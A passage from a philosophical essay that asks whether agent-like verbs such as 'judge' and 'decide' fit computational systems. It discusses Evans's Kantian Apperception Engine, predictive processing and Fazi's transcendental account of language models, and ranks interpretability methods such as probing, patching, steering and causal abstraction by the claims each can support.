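For the same readings, the engine also found a theory with no third sensor, in which a and b have hidden internal states. Both theories score 15 and predict the same readings for a and b, so which one the program returns depends on details of the search. A person who judged that there was a third light would think there was something to look for, whereas in the engine the extra object only helps to generate the right sequence.

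### What the unity conditions contribute

A theory must also meet four unity conditions inspired by Kant. Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects at every moment. Conceptual unity requires every property and relation to appear in some constraint. Static unity requires all the facts at each moment to satisfy the constraints. Temporal unity requires causal rules, which hold for all objects at all times, to connect each moment to the next.

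Evans bases the causal requirement on Kant's claim that judgment fixes the role each representation plays. Suppose someone sees a jumper clean and then dirty. On Evans's reading, she can put the two states in that order only if she has a causal rule, for example that wallowing in mud makes clothes dirty. Longuenesse thinks she need only be committed to looking for a rule. Evans chose the stronger requirement because a system that contained only the belief that some rule exists couldn't predict anything. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves out the commitment to look for a rule, the part of Longuenesse's account that most resembles a thinker's own attitude.

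Evans and colleagues tested the engine in five domains. They counted a task as solved only if the engine got every hidden value right.

| Domain | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences of the kind used in intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch readings of the same cells | 20 | 85% |
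| Moving objects that hide one another | 20 | 90% |

In the first domain, the engine was not told which cells were neighbours and inferred a spatial order from the readings alone. Small neural networks did far worse on these tasks, but Evans and colleagues trained each of them on a single sequence of under 300 bits. The comparison therefore shows how much built-in assumptions help when data are scarce, but is weak evidence about networks trained on vast amounts of text. The original engine also handled noise badly. After one stray reading, it added hidden states to count the moments until the exception. A noise-tolerant version reached 88% accuracy with 30% of the readings mislabelled, though it needed longer sequences to find a pattern. In *Kant's Cognitive Architecture*, Evans (2020) extended the engine to raw images.

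Evans and colleagues write that performance drops noticeably when they remove each of the four unity conditions, but they report removing only two. Temporal unity holds automatically for any theory in their programming language, and though static unity doesn't, they report no test without it. Without spatial unity, the engine solved about four fewer of the 256 cell tasks and one fewer letter sequence. (The background information supplied with the musical tasks already guaranteed spatial unity.) Without conceptual unity, no score in the three domains they tested was above 7%, because facts persist until something incompatible replaces them. If no constraint makes "on" incompatible with "off", a light that was once on stays on forever, even while it is also off. This result shows that the programming language needs constraints, which is weak evidence that minds do.

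The unity conditions are also easy to satisfy. Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a unified theory, though it may be a useless one. For a light that alternates between on and off for seven moments, they describe a theory that gives the light seven hidden states, one per moment, and makes it part of an invented "world" object. This theory is unified but doesn't capture the alternation. Some further criterion is needed to select better theories. Evans's program favours short ones, which he admits goes beyond anything Kant says. Without this criterion, scores fell clearly only in music, probably because the search begins with small theories anyway.

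### What becomes of "judgment" in the engine

In a later experiment, Evans gave the engine fifty readings from two light sensors without saying which ones were simultaneous. Any two consecutive readings could be simultaneous or successive, so there were 2⁴⁹ ways to group them. The engine grouped the readings into moments, sorted shades of grey into two classes and again posited an unseen third sensor. Because Kant thinks concepts need something in intuition to apply to, the program also assigned the unseen sensor a particular shade at each moment.

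Evans matches the parts of this program to Kant's faculties. The power of judgment, which brings things under concepts, is a small neural network that sorts the shades. The capacity to judge is the search for rules, and a judgment is a rule or constraint in the resulting theory. The imagination is a set of instructions that let the solver link the readings in any way that meets the conditions.

Evans uses some agent-like wording, writing that the imagination is "free to construct any determination it pleases" and that the engine "must decide, somehow" between interpretations. In this engine, unlike in a language model, anyone can look up what these words stand for. "Free" means that the solver has no other restrictions, and "decide" means that the program compares scores for brevity and for how finely the theory distinguishes shades. On a functional reading, "decide" is accurate, because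 different scoring could change which theory the program outputs. But comparing scores is no more a literal decision than checking a monkey's running total against a limit.

The word "judgment" has more to support it. A rule in the theory can be false, and the program relies on it to fill gaps, which it wouldn't do with a mere supposition. The engine also preserves Kant's distinction between sensing and judging. Kant writes that the senses don't err because they don't judge at all (A293/B350). Evans accordingly treats the judgment that a jumper is dirty as true or false, but not the seeing of its dirtiness. So even in a program built on Kant's theory, much of the combining isn't called judging, although judgments have to support it.

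Evans acknowledges what the engine lacks. It has no self-consciousness, so nothing in it corresponds to the "I think". It doesn't need Kant's reproduction because it receives the whole sequence at once. If another reading arrived, it would have to build a new theory from scratch. Elsewhere, Evans says that Kant's thinker continually revises his rules, and that one who stopped making new ones "would be merely a machine", a description that also fits the present engine.

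Evans prefers explicit rules, partly so that people can read and verify them, but a rule that a researcher can read may still be inaccessible to the system that uses it. Suppose a programmer writes "if the balance is below zero, refuse the payment", and a compiler translates this into machine instructions. The process that runs those instructions has no access to the programmer's sentence. Similarly, the rules of synthesis could shape what a person experiences without her being able to state them.

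Evans seems to accept something like this. He explains in a note that when he says I must unify my intuitions, he means sub-personal processes, not anything the agent does deliberately or consciously. Yet he also writes that the agent "binds" itself to a rule, and that for Kant I am bound by rules "that I myself create". Here he moves from what happens in a person's parts to what the person does. The engine shows that a process can construct rules, but it doesn't show that anyone is bound by them as a result.

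Any such rules in a language model are implicit in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Evans finds it unclear how a system with only implicit rules could detect whether it meets Kant's conditions. But a system might meet the conditions without detecting that it does.

### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience on which the brain continually predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. In the simplest case,

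new estimate = old estimate + w × (input − prediction)

where w is larger when the input is more reliable. If someone expects a cup to weigh 300 grams, the feel of it suggests 500, and w is 0.5, her new estimate is 400.

The theory continues Helmholtz's account of unconscious inference, and much of it is Kantian. A person's perception depends on a structure her mind supplies as well as on what reaches her senses. Evans finds some truth in the philosopher Andy Clark's description of perception as "a kind of controlled hallucination", because Evans's own engine fills in shades for a sensor it never receives readings from.

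Evans and colleagues nevertheless think that making sense of input takes more than predicting it. They treat successful prediction as a sign that a system has a theory of its input, and they think the theory is what matters. A defender of predictive processing could answer that predicting a complicated world well requires a model of its objects and causes. If so, the disagreement may be fairly small.

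Two differences between predictive processing and Kant's account matter for the word "judge." First, in predictive processing, parts of the brain make the corrections, usually without the person's awareness, whereas in Kant a judgment belongs to a thinker who can claim it as hers. Second, prediction error doesn't track whether a judgment is false. A woman looking at a very good wax apple may have almost no prediction error while falsely judging that it is an apple. The prediction error comes when she bites into it. An irregularly flickering lamp produces repeated prediction errors in a man who correctly judges that it is flickering. So a researcher who finds an error signal in a brain or a network hasn't yet found a mistaken judgment.

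### A unity without a self

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi applies Kant to language models without trying to build his theory into a program. Developing a proposal she first made in 2024, she argues that a language model combines its representations of tokens into a "world within" that has its own coherence, and that the unity of this world is "that of a structure, not of a self".

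She points out that Kant's "I" is a formal condition of thinking and not a particular person, so nothing in his theory restricts synthesis to human beings. But she rejects "computational Kantianism", the view that Kant's categories are like operations in a computer, and she is sceptical that the mind is a computational process. She hypothesises the reverse, that computation might be a type of mind.

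Many things have structural unity, so it doesn't by itself support much agent-like vocabulary. A railway timetable has parts that depend on one another, but it doesn't synthesise anything. Fazi would answer that a language model is active, since it uses its structure to generate text. This makes "combine" a reasonable word for what the model does, but "judge" would require the further claim that the model takes something to be true.

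Shane Denson accepts that language models synthesise but would replace Kant's model of synthesis with one from the early Sartre. As Fazi reports it, Sartre describes an impersonal stream of experience that comes before any self, and Denson thinks synthesis of this kind doesn't depend on representation. He also denies that the models have a separate world. People who call some outputs "hallucinations", meaning plausible falsehoods, must assume that the outputs are about the world people live in. Denson relies here on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that nobody can recognise something as language without being able to interpret some of it.

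Fazi replies that such outputs are errors only for human readers. For the model, they are "true insofar as coherent with its encodings". She compares language models to visitors from another planet, who would still approach us from their own world even if we found ways to communicate. She also thinks computers work by representing things, so an account of synthesis without representation doesn't fit them.

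If Fazi is right about error, it is hard to see how a language model could judge, because to take something to be true is to risk being wrong about more than one's own coherence. But Lindsey and colleagues studied an answer about Andrej Karpathy that Claude 3.5 Haiku invented, and this case gives some reason to doubt her. The model has a default mechanism for declining to answer. If training shaped this mechanism to keep the model from inventing answers, the mechanism failed at its task whether or not anyone read the output. People chose the training, so the standard for failure depends partly on them, but it doesn't depend only on how a reader interprets the output.

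Denson's alternative has a different problem. Readers treat the text as being about their world, but that doesn't show that the model does. And Sartre was describing consciousness, so Denson would have to explain what replaces the stream of experience in a system that may have no experience.

### Objections to a functionalist Kant

Evans's program fits Kitcher's and Brook's readings of Kant as an early functionalist, someone who defines mental states by what they do. McCormick argues in *Questions about functionalism in Kant's philosophy of mind* that the resemblance is superficial, although he agrees that cognitive science can learn from Kant.

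Two of McCormick's objections concern Kant's aims. He argues that Kant's transcendental method, which asks what makes experience possible, is more powerful than the functionalist's method, and that Kant's theory makes stronger claims about what exists. A functionalist can accept both points and still borrow Kant's description of synthesis, just as an engineer can use a geometrical proof without sharing the geometer's view of what numbers and shapes are. McCormick also thinks functionalism is poorly equipped to identify the specific architecture that Kant finds in the mind. Evans's program partly answers this objection by assigning separate functions to imagination, the power of judgment and the capacity to judge, but Evans had to choose those functions and took them from Kant.

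McCormick's objection about causation is harder to answer. A functionalist explains synthesis by the causes and effects of mental states. For Kant, however, causal relations are a product of cognitive processing, so the functionalist seems to presuppose what synthesis is meant to explain. One possible reply is that the engine's causal rules are about the lights, while electrical events in a chip make the program run, and researchers can study the chip without using the engine's rules. A Kantian will say that the researchers' knowledge of the chip depends on synthesis. That may be so, but their knowledge of nerves and muscles would then depend on it too, so this is no special reason to withhold "judge" from a computational process.

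McCormick says that functionalism overlooks a problem that arises when the mind tries to analyse itself. Evans's engine avoids this problem only because it can't observe its own activity. Evans hopes to give a later version some access to its own activity, and points out that a theory it built about itself could be wrong, as Kant thought people's theories about themselves could be.

### Being wrong and malfunctioning

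A further objection concerns the standard that a judge has to meet. Suppose a clerk adds up a bill and forgets to carry the one. When a colleague points this out, she accepts that she should have carried it and withdraws her total. A cash register with a worn gear may print the same wrong total, but it was never trying to follow the rules of addition and has nothing to withdraw. According to this objection, a mechanism only conforms to a rule or fails to conform, whereas the clerk can recognise a rule as binding on her and be mistaken by its standard. Kant's rules set standards, so a program that merely behaves in accordance with them would leave out what makes them rules.

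The engine's failures illustrate the objection. In 7 of the 256 cell tasks, it found a unified theory that fitted every reading it had but predicted the hidden row wrongly. Nothing in the engine marked this as a mistake. If the researchers had supplied the hidden row, the engine would have started a new search without withdrawing the old theory, because it keeps no record of having relied on that theory.

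One reply is that a mechanism can fail by a standard of its own. On Shea's account, for example, a state that misrepresents something can explain why a system fails at its task. That seems right, and it makes "only conforms or fails to conform" too crude. But a heart that pumps badly also fails at its task without being mistaken. Misrepresenting something comes closer to being mistaken, but it still doesn't involve recognising a standard.

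A defender of the engine could add this recognition by building a program that stores its reasons and withdraws a conclusion when one of them turns out to be false. The critic may answer that this is just more mechanism conforming to one more rule. But the clerk's recognition of her mistake presumably has a mechanism too, so the same objection would apply to her. The objection also leads to Ryle's regress. If the clerk had to recognise any rule as binding before she could apply it correctly, and that recognition could itself go right or wrong, she would need a further recognition every time. At some point, she must follow rules without considering them.

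The objection is more convincing as a claim about whole thinkers. The clerk then has to be able to accept correction of her result, but she doesn't have to recognise a rule at each step of her arithmetic. On this version, a system that withdraws a conclusion because its grounds have failed is a much better candidate for literal judging than one that just produces a different output next time. A circuit inside that system could still contribute to judging without being a judge. Similarly, in Kant's own theory, only the thinker who could claim the result of a "blind" synthesis can recognise a rule as binding.

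| | Kant | Computational accounts | Does the difference bear on the verb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | One thinker could claim all the representations as hers | Linked objects and facts in the engine; a coherent structure for Fazi | Not by itself, since a structure can be unified without judging anything |
| Rules | Standards that a thinker can get right or wrong | Explicit statements in the engine; regularities in a network's weights | Yes, for literal "judge" |
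| Error | A judgment that is false of its object | A wrong prediction, a mismatch with input, or failure at a task | Yes, because judging requires something to be wrong about |
| Activity | The subject's own act | A search or calculation | Yes, for literal "judge" and "decide"; functional uses need only a causal role |
| Consciousness | The thinker must at least be able to claim the result; for the later Kitcher, the act itself is conscious | Absent from the engine's design; unnecessary for predictive processing | Disputed: yes for Searle and the later Kitcher, no for Helmholtz |
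| Subject | A thinker | A program, a part of a brain, or a structure | Yes, because a verb may fit the whole system and not its parts |

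## What each interpretability method can show

Researchers can test whether a network meets some of these conditions, but successful experiments vary in how much they show. Finding information in an activation is weaker evidence than finding that the network uses it, and neither result shows that the network follows a particular procedure. This table ranks the main methods roughly by the strength of the claim they can support, starting with the weakest.

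| Method | Input | Operation | Output | Strongest verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations with known labels | Fit a weighted sum that predicts the label | A probability for each new activation | "carries information about" |
| Ablation | A run of the network | Switch a component off | Any change in performance | "relies on" |
| Patching | Runs on two contrasting prompts | Copy an activation from one run into the other | How far the answer shifts | "uses" |
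| Steering | A run and a direction in activation space | Push the activations in that direction | The new behaviour | "is enough to change" |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and a more readable stand-in for the network | Trace how features affect one another | A map of routes from prompt to answer | "contributes to, by way of" |
| Causal abstraction | A network and a written procedure | Make matching changes to both | How often their answers agree | "implements" |

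None of the verbs in the last column is agent-like. A researcher who uses "decides" to describe one of these results is making a further claim and has to defend it separately.

### Reading information off an activation

A linear probe is a very small classifier that looks for one property, such as whether the current word is a noun:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds the products and b, and uses the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), to turn the total z into a probability p. If h is (1, 3), w is (0.5, 1) and b is −1.5, the total is 2 and p is 0.88. Researchers fit w and b on activations for which they know the right answer, then test the probe on new ones.

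A good score shows that the activations carry information about nouns in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, but not that the network uses this information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With a good enough instrument, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents it.

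The probe may also have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this in probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task gave every word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe is so good at memorising, its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

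*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, a probe should do equally well at the control task whatever activations it is given. But Hewitt and Liang found that their linear probe did worse at this task with activations from ELMo's second layer than with those from its first. They think the first layer makes words easier to identify. So a control score is a useful warning, but not an exact measure of what the probe has learned by itself.

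Researchers can adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a chain of reasoning will work. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. As a control, the study also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the real probes it reports for two models beat these controls.

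Even an honest probe may find only what the text already gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple facts about the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a set of probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but a classifier that used only short strings of text from the conversations was right 92% to 98% of the time. The probes' accuracy is therefore not enough evidence that the chatbot "knows" how old its users are. As Garg points out, the result doesn't refute that claim either, because the conversations were role-played to reveal these facts, so a probe could add little to what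 the text already showed. The baseline also depends on which simple features a researcher thinks of including.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of the network and see what gets worse. If the network stops getting plurals right, it presumably relied on that part. But networks spread information over many neurons, and one neuron usually helps encode several things, so switching it off can do damage unrelated to the hypothesis. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret, because other parts may take over, as other brain areas may have done when researchers silenced the monkeys' parietal neurons.

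A more careful version removes or reverses one piece of information and leaves the rest. Millière and Buckner describe how Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, another language model from 2018. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", not "man", so it helps to know where the clause about the man ends. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a word was inside such a clause. They then altered the activation for the main verb so that the probes classified it as inside the clause, and checked whether BERT made more agreement errors. An increase, as grammar predicts, would be evidence that BERT uses the clause boundary, and the probes alone couldn't provide that evidence.

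Patching compares two prompts. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is". They repeat the Germany run but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the France run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that affects the output.

To measure the effect, researchers can score each run by how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Berlin". Suppose the score is 3 in the France run (the "clean" run), −1 in the Germany run (the "corrupted" run) and 2 in the patched run. Then

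(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

A result of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the preference for "Paris". Patching a different component might also give 0.75, for example if the same information passes through both in turn, so a result of 0.75 doesn't mean that the component is responsible for three quarters of the preference.

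The results of patching depend on the pair of prompts. If both prompts ask for a capital, the experiment can't identify the parts of the network that respond to the word "capital". The same problem affects claims that a component decides something. Suppose researchers contrast a question about a famous athlete with one about an unknown athlete, and find a component whose activation switches the model from declining to answering. The component might control whether the model answers, or it might only detect that a name is familiar. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would need prompts in which a familiar name appears in a question the model declines for some other reason.

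### Changing behaviour by steering

Steering adds a direction v to the network's activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If the behaviour changes as expected, the intervention is enough to change it. This is a strong result for anyone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't show that the network normally produces the behaviour in this way. Similarly, you can change the time on a clock by pushing its hands without learning much about what usually moves them. The risk of drawing the wrong conclusion about how the network normally works is greater when α is large, as it was in Lindsey and colleagues' tests on Haiku, because the network may then be working with activations it would never otherwise produce.

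### Black and white, or mine and yours

Experiments on the board game Othello combine probing with steering. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves such as "D3, E3". Its training included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

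The study found that probes could nevertheless read the positions of the discs from the network's activations. Linear probes correctly classified only 75% of the squares, while probes with an extra layer reached about 98%. This suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another possibility, that the more powerful probes had computed the disc positions themselves.

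Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of the squares correctly. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are one's own. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to reverse its output on every other move, which is possible with an extra layer but not with a weighted sum alone.

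The labels also affect how impressive the scores are. Garg calculated that a method that remembers who placed each disc, but ignores every flip, would label about 80% of the squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white did worse. The probe for mine and yours closed 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and perfect accuracy, so it had picked up the effect of the flips. A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the network had no representation of the board, but a failed probe shows only that one concept can't be read in one form.

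Nanda and colleagues then steered the network in 1,000 positions by pushing its activations along these directions to turn one player's disc into the other's. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and found an average of 2.72 errors without the push and 0.10 with it. This shows that the network uses the information in these directions to predict moves. The researchers describe the intervention as making the model "believe in an altered board state". This is reasonable as a functional description, since the activations work as a record of the board that the predictions depend on, but the experiment doesn't provide enough support for taking "believe" literally.

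Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the label "mine" only means "belongs to whoever moves next". But the word also suggests a player who has a side. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the labels "current" and "opponent" for the same network. These describe the finding equally well without suggesting a self.

Late in the game, it is often false to say that the network looks at the board and then chooses a move. Nanda and colleagues found that they could read the correct moves from an earlier layer than the correct board, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. When they steered the network by altering its board representation in these positions, the moves still changed, with only 0.11 errors on average. So the board representation affects the moves even when the network seems to have another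 way to compute them, which steering alone wouldn't have revealed.

The basic finding seems fairly secure. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. But a network doesn't always use the board representation that a probe finds in it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer network, and Millière and Buckner describe the same research as finding that shallow networks don't use the representation to predict moves.

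### Sparse features and attribution graphs

In the Othello studies, the researchers chose the concepts and then looked for them. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with reverse engineering, where researchers first divide the network into parts and then try to find out what each part does. One common way to find such parts is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation using a few features from a very long list:

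f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first line turns the activation h into a list f of feature strengths, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line tries to rebuild h from those features, and ĥ is the result. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises poor copies of h, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researcher sets the balance between them by choosing λ.

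Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should look for, so it can find ones they would not have thought of. But people still have to label the features, and a label alone supports little more than a probe does, because it describes when the feature is active and not what the network does with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists several further problems. Some features are duplicates or are never active, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different list of features. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", where the experimenter's settings determine how fine the features are. For example, one autoencoder might have a single feature for dogs where another has several for different breeds.

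An attribution graph shows how features affect one another as the model produces an answer. To draw one, Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by swapping the original model's MLP layers for a more readable network that imitates them, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The imitation isn't perfect, so for the prompt they want to study, they add error terms that supply whatever the features missed. They also keep how much the attention layers draw on each word the same as in the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

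This makes it easy to calculate how features affect one another. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and the weight between it and a later "Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer, and leaves out the weaker ones. When Lindsey and colleagues write that one pathway is "outvoted" by another, they could instead say that its contributions add up to a smaller sum.

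Strictly speaking, the graph describes the replacement model. Error terms make that model's output match the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. A graph could have the first property without the second. Such a graph also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model drew on one word and not another.

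Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. Successful tests support a claim about the model's intermediate steps, such as that it gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas". An untested graph is weaker evidence than a good patching experiment, even though it describes the computation in more detail.

### Testing for a whole procedure

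Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a procedure that a researcher has written down. For example, a puzzle might have two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One procedure checks the first pair, then the second, and then compares the results. An alignment map assigns each of these intermediate results to a part of the network's activations.

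In the puzzle A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the puzzle D, E, F, F, the first pair doesn't match. If someone solving the first puzzle replaced her result for the first pair with the result for the first pair in the second puzzle, she would have two pairs that don't match and would answer "yes". The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the corresponding part of its activations from its run on the second puzzle into its run on the first. If the network implements the procedure, it should also change its answer to "yes". The researcher repeats this with many pairs of puzzles and counts how often the network and the procedure give the same answer.

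A high score is stronger evidence than a successful patch, because the procedure has to predict the result of many different swaps. Someone would want this kind of evidence for a claim such as "the model checks whether it recognises the name, and then decides whether to answer".

### When any network fits any procedure

The choice of alignment map matters a great deal. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any procedure for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. It also assumes that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that would lead to it, and that the network has enough room to fit the procedure's steps in the right order.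 Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions hold, at least approximately, for most networks that people study.

The result holds because each input produces distinct activations, so a complex enough map can identify the input from them, compute the intermediate results itself and assign them to whichever part of the network the researcher has chosen. After a swap, the map can select an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation credited to the network, just as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

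The experiments went further than the theorem. The researchers gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The procedure checks the order of the names and picks the other person. With a flexible map, it fitted even the two smallest models, which had never learned the task, and it perfectly fitted untrained models, whose weights were still random. On the puzzle with pairs, an untrained network matched the procedure more than 80% of the time.

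A flexible map didn't always succeed in practice. One procedure for the puzzle copied the first item and worked out the rest in a single step, and agreement with it stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it may not be possible to find one.

This is a serious problem for claims that a network runs a decision procedure. Suppose one researcher says a model lists its options, compares them and picks the best, while another says it looks up a stored response. If both procedures give the same answers as the model, the theorem implies that each fits the model under some map. Both might also fit an untrained network, which nobody thinks is comparing options. So a perfect score with an unrestricted map gives no reason to say that the model "decides" rather than looks up a response.

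One way to avoid this is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't calculate much. When Sutter and colleagues did this, agreement with the names procedure rose as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But linear maps are appropriate only if the network encodes the information linearly. Othello-GPT encodes its board linearly, as researchers can see when they use the right labels, but there is good evidence that networks encode some other things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where a linear map scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

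Another restriction is to test the map on material that wasn't used to fit it. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used new names, apparently because it had learned something about particular names instead of finding a general step in the model. A researcher can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and discount any result that the copy matches.

A simple map that works on new inputs and fails on an untrained network is good evidence that the trained network has something like the procedure's intermediate steps, but it doesn't show whether the procedure amounts to deciding.

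### Language models that describe activations

Some recent methods describe activations in ordinary English. One that Barez and colleagues include is LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions, such as "What is the assistant about to do?", whose answers they already know. They can then ask about new activations. This is much more flexible than a probe, because one fine-tuned model can answer many questions without being trained for each.

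A describer might output "The model has decided to refuse" for an activation, but the verb may come from the describer. Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe one another as deciding and wanting things, and the answers used to train the describer may contain the same words. If the researchers had written "a refusal is likely" in those answers, the describer might have used that wording for the same activation and been just as accurate. If so, the description is accurate in predicting a refusal, and "decided" is a matter of style.

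A describer is in effect a very powerful probe, so the earlier worries about probes apply even more. It may have learned enough about conversations to infer the answer from a few clues in the activation. Researchers could estimate how much it infers this way by giving a similar describer only the prompt text, which would provide a floor in Garg's sense. They could also change the activation and check whether the description and the model's behaviour change together. If both change, the description tracks something the model uses. But this would not show that "decided" is the right word for it, because "a refusal is likely" would pass the same test.

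The difficulty remains when a copy of the model writes the descriptions, because the copy has learned the same human vocabulary, even though the model may seem to be reporting on itself. Barez and colleagues treat research on self-interpreting models as a separate approach and discuss how to check the models' reports before relying on them.

### More than one way to divide a network

Different methods may divide the same network differently, which raises the question of which division is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's learned structure contains a single ideal explanation of how it generalises, and that researchers should try to extract it. If they are right, there is a definite fact about whether a claim about a network's parts is correct.

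Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues would similarly judge a division of a network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. On this view, feature splitting need not be a failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model can tell dog breeds apart needs finer features than someone who wants to know whether it can tell dogs from cars.

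The case for accepting several divisions is stronger at present. The Othello board can be described as 64 separate squares, each with its own directions, or as a combination of directions for squares and directions for colours, as in the 2026 study that uses "current" and "opponent". Both can describe the same activations, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that the steps match wouldn't obviously select one. Sutter and colleagues also cite work by Maxime Méloux and others showing that more than one algorithm can fit the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that a better theory will eventually rule out all but one, but researchers describing networks today can't rely on that.

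Researchers can accept several ways of dividing a network into parts, but each division has to predict what happens when they change those parts, including on prompts they haven't tried. Similarly, maps of a city by postcode and by school district can both be accurate, and either can contain mistakes.

How a researcher divides a network into components also affects how apt a word such as "decides" seems. In a coarse division, one component may determine whether the model answers. A finer division of the same network may contain a hundred features that each make an answer slightly more or less likely. Both descriptions can be true, but the coarse one makes it much easier to imagine that a component is deciding. If no other reasonable division contains that component, the impression probably comes more from the researcher's choices than from the network.

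## Testing the word judge

Showing that a network uses a piece of information doesn't show that it judges anything. Philosophers have proposed several further conditions for judging, ranging from one that a simple device could meet to one that may exclude every animal except humans. The nurse who reads a thermometer and concludes that a child has a fever meets them all, so she is a useful comparison.

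### What judging requires

A judgment must at least have content that can be true or false, as "this child has a fever" does and the word "fever" alone doesn't. A feature labelled "preeclampsia" is more like the word alone, since it doesn't indicate who has preeclampsia or whether anyone does.

Someone who judges also accepts the content as true. The nurse could wonder whether the child has a fever, or suppose that he does, without accepting it. Once she has judged that the child has a fever, she acts on this by default, for instance by looking for the paracetamol.

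A judgment must also be responsive to evidence. The nurse would change her mind if two other thermometers showed 37°C. People are often stubborn, so a judgment need not change whenever there is good evidence against it. But a state that no evidence could change would be more like the look of the sunset in Helmholtz's example, which stays the same whatever the observer knows.

Paul Boghossian adds a requirement in *What Is Inference?* (2014), which he calls the taking condition. A person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. Suppose a man expects rain whenever he smells fresh paint, because it once rained while he was painting a fence. If he doesn't regard the smell as a reason to expect rain, he hasn't inferred anything, even though the smell reliably causes the expectation. The condition applies only to judgments that rest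 on inference. Someone who looks out of the window and judges that it is raining may not have inferred this from anything.

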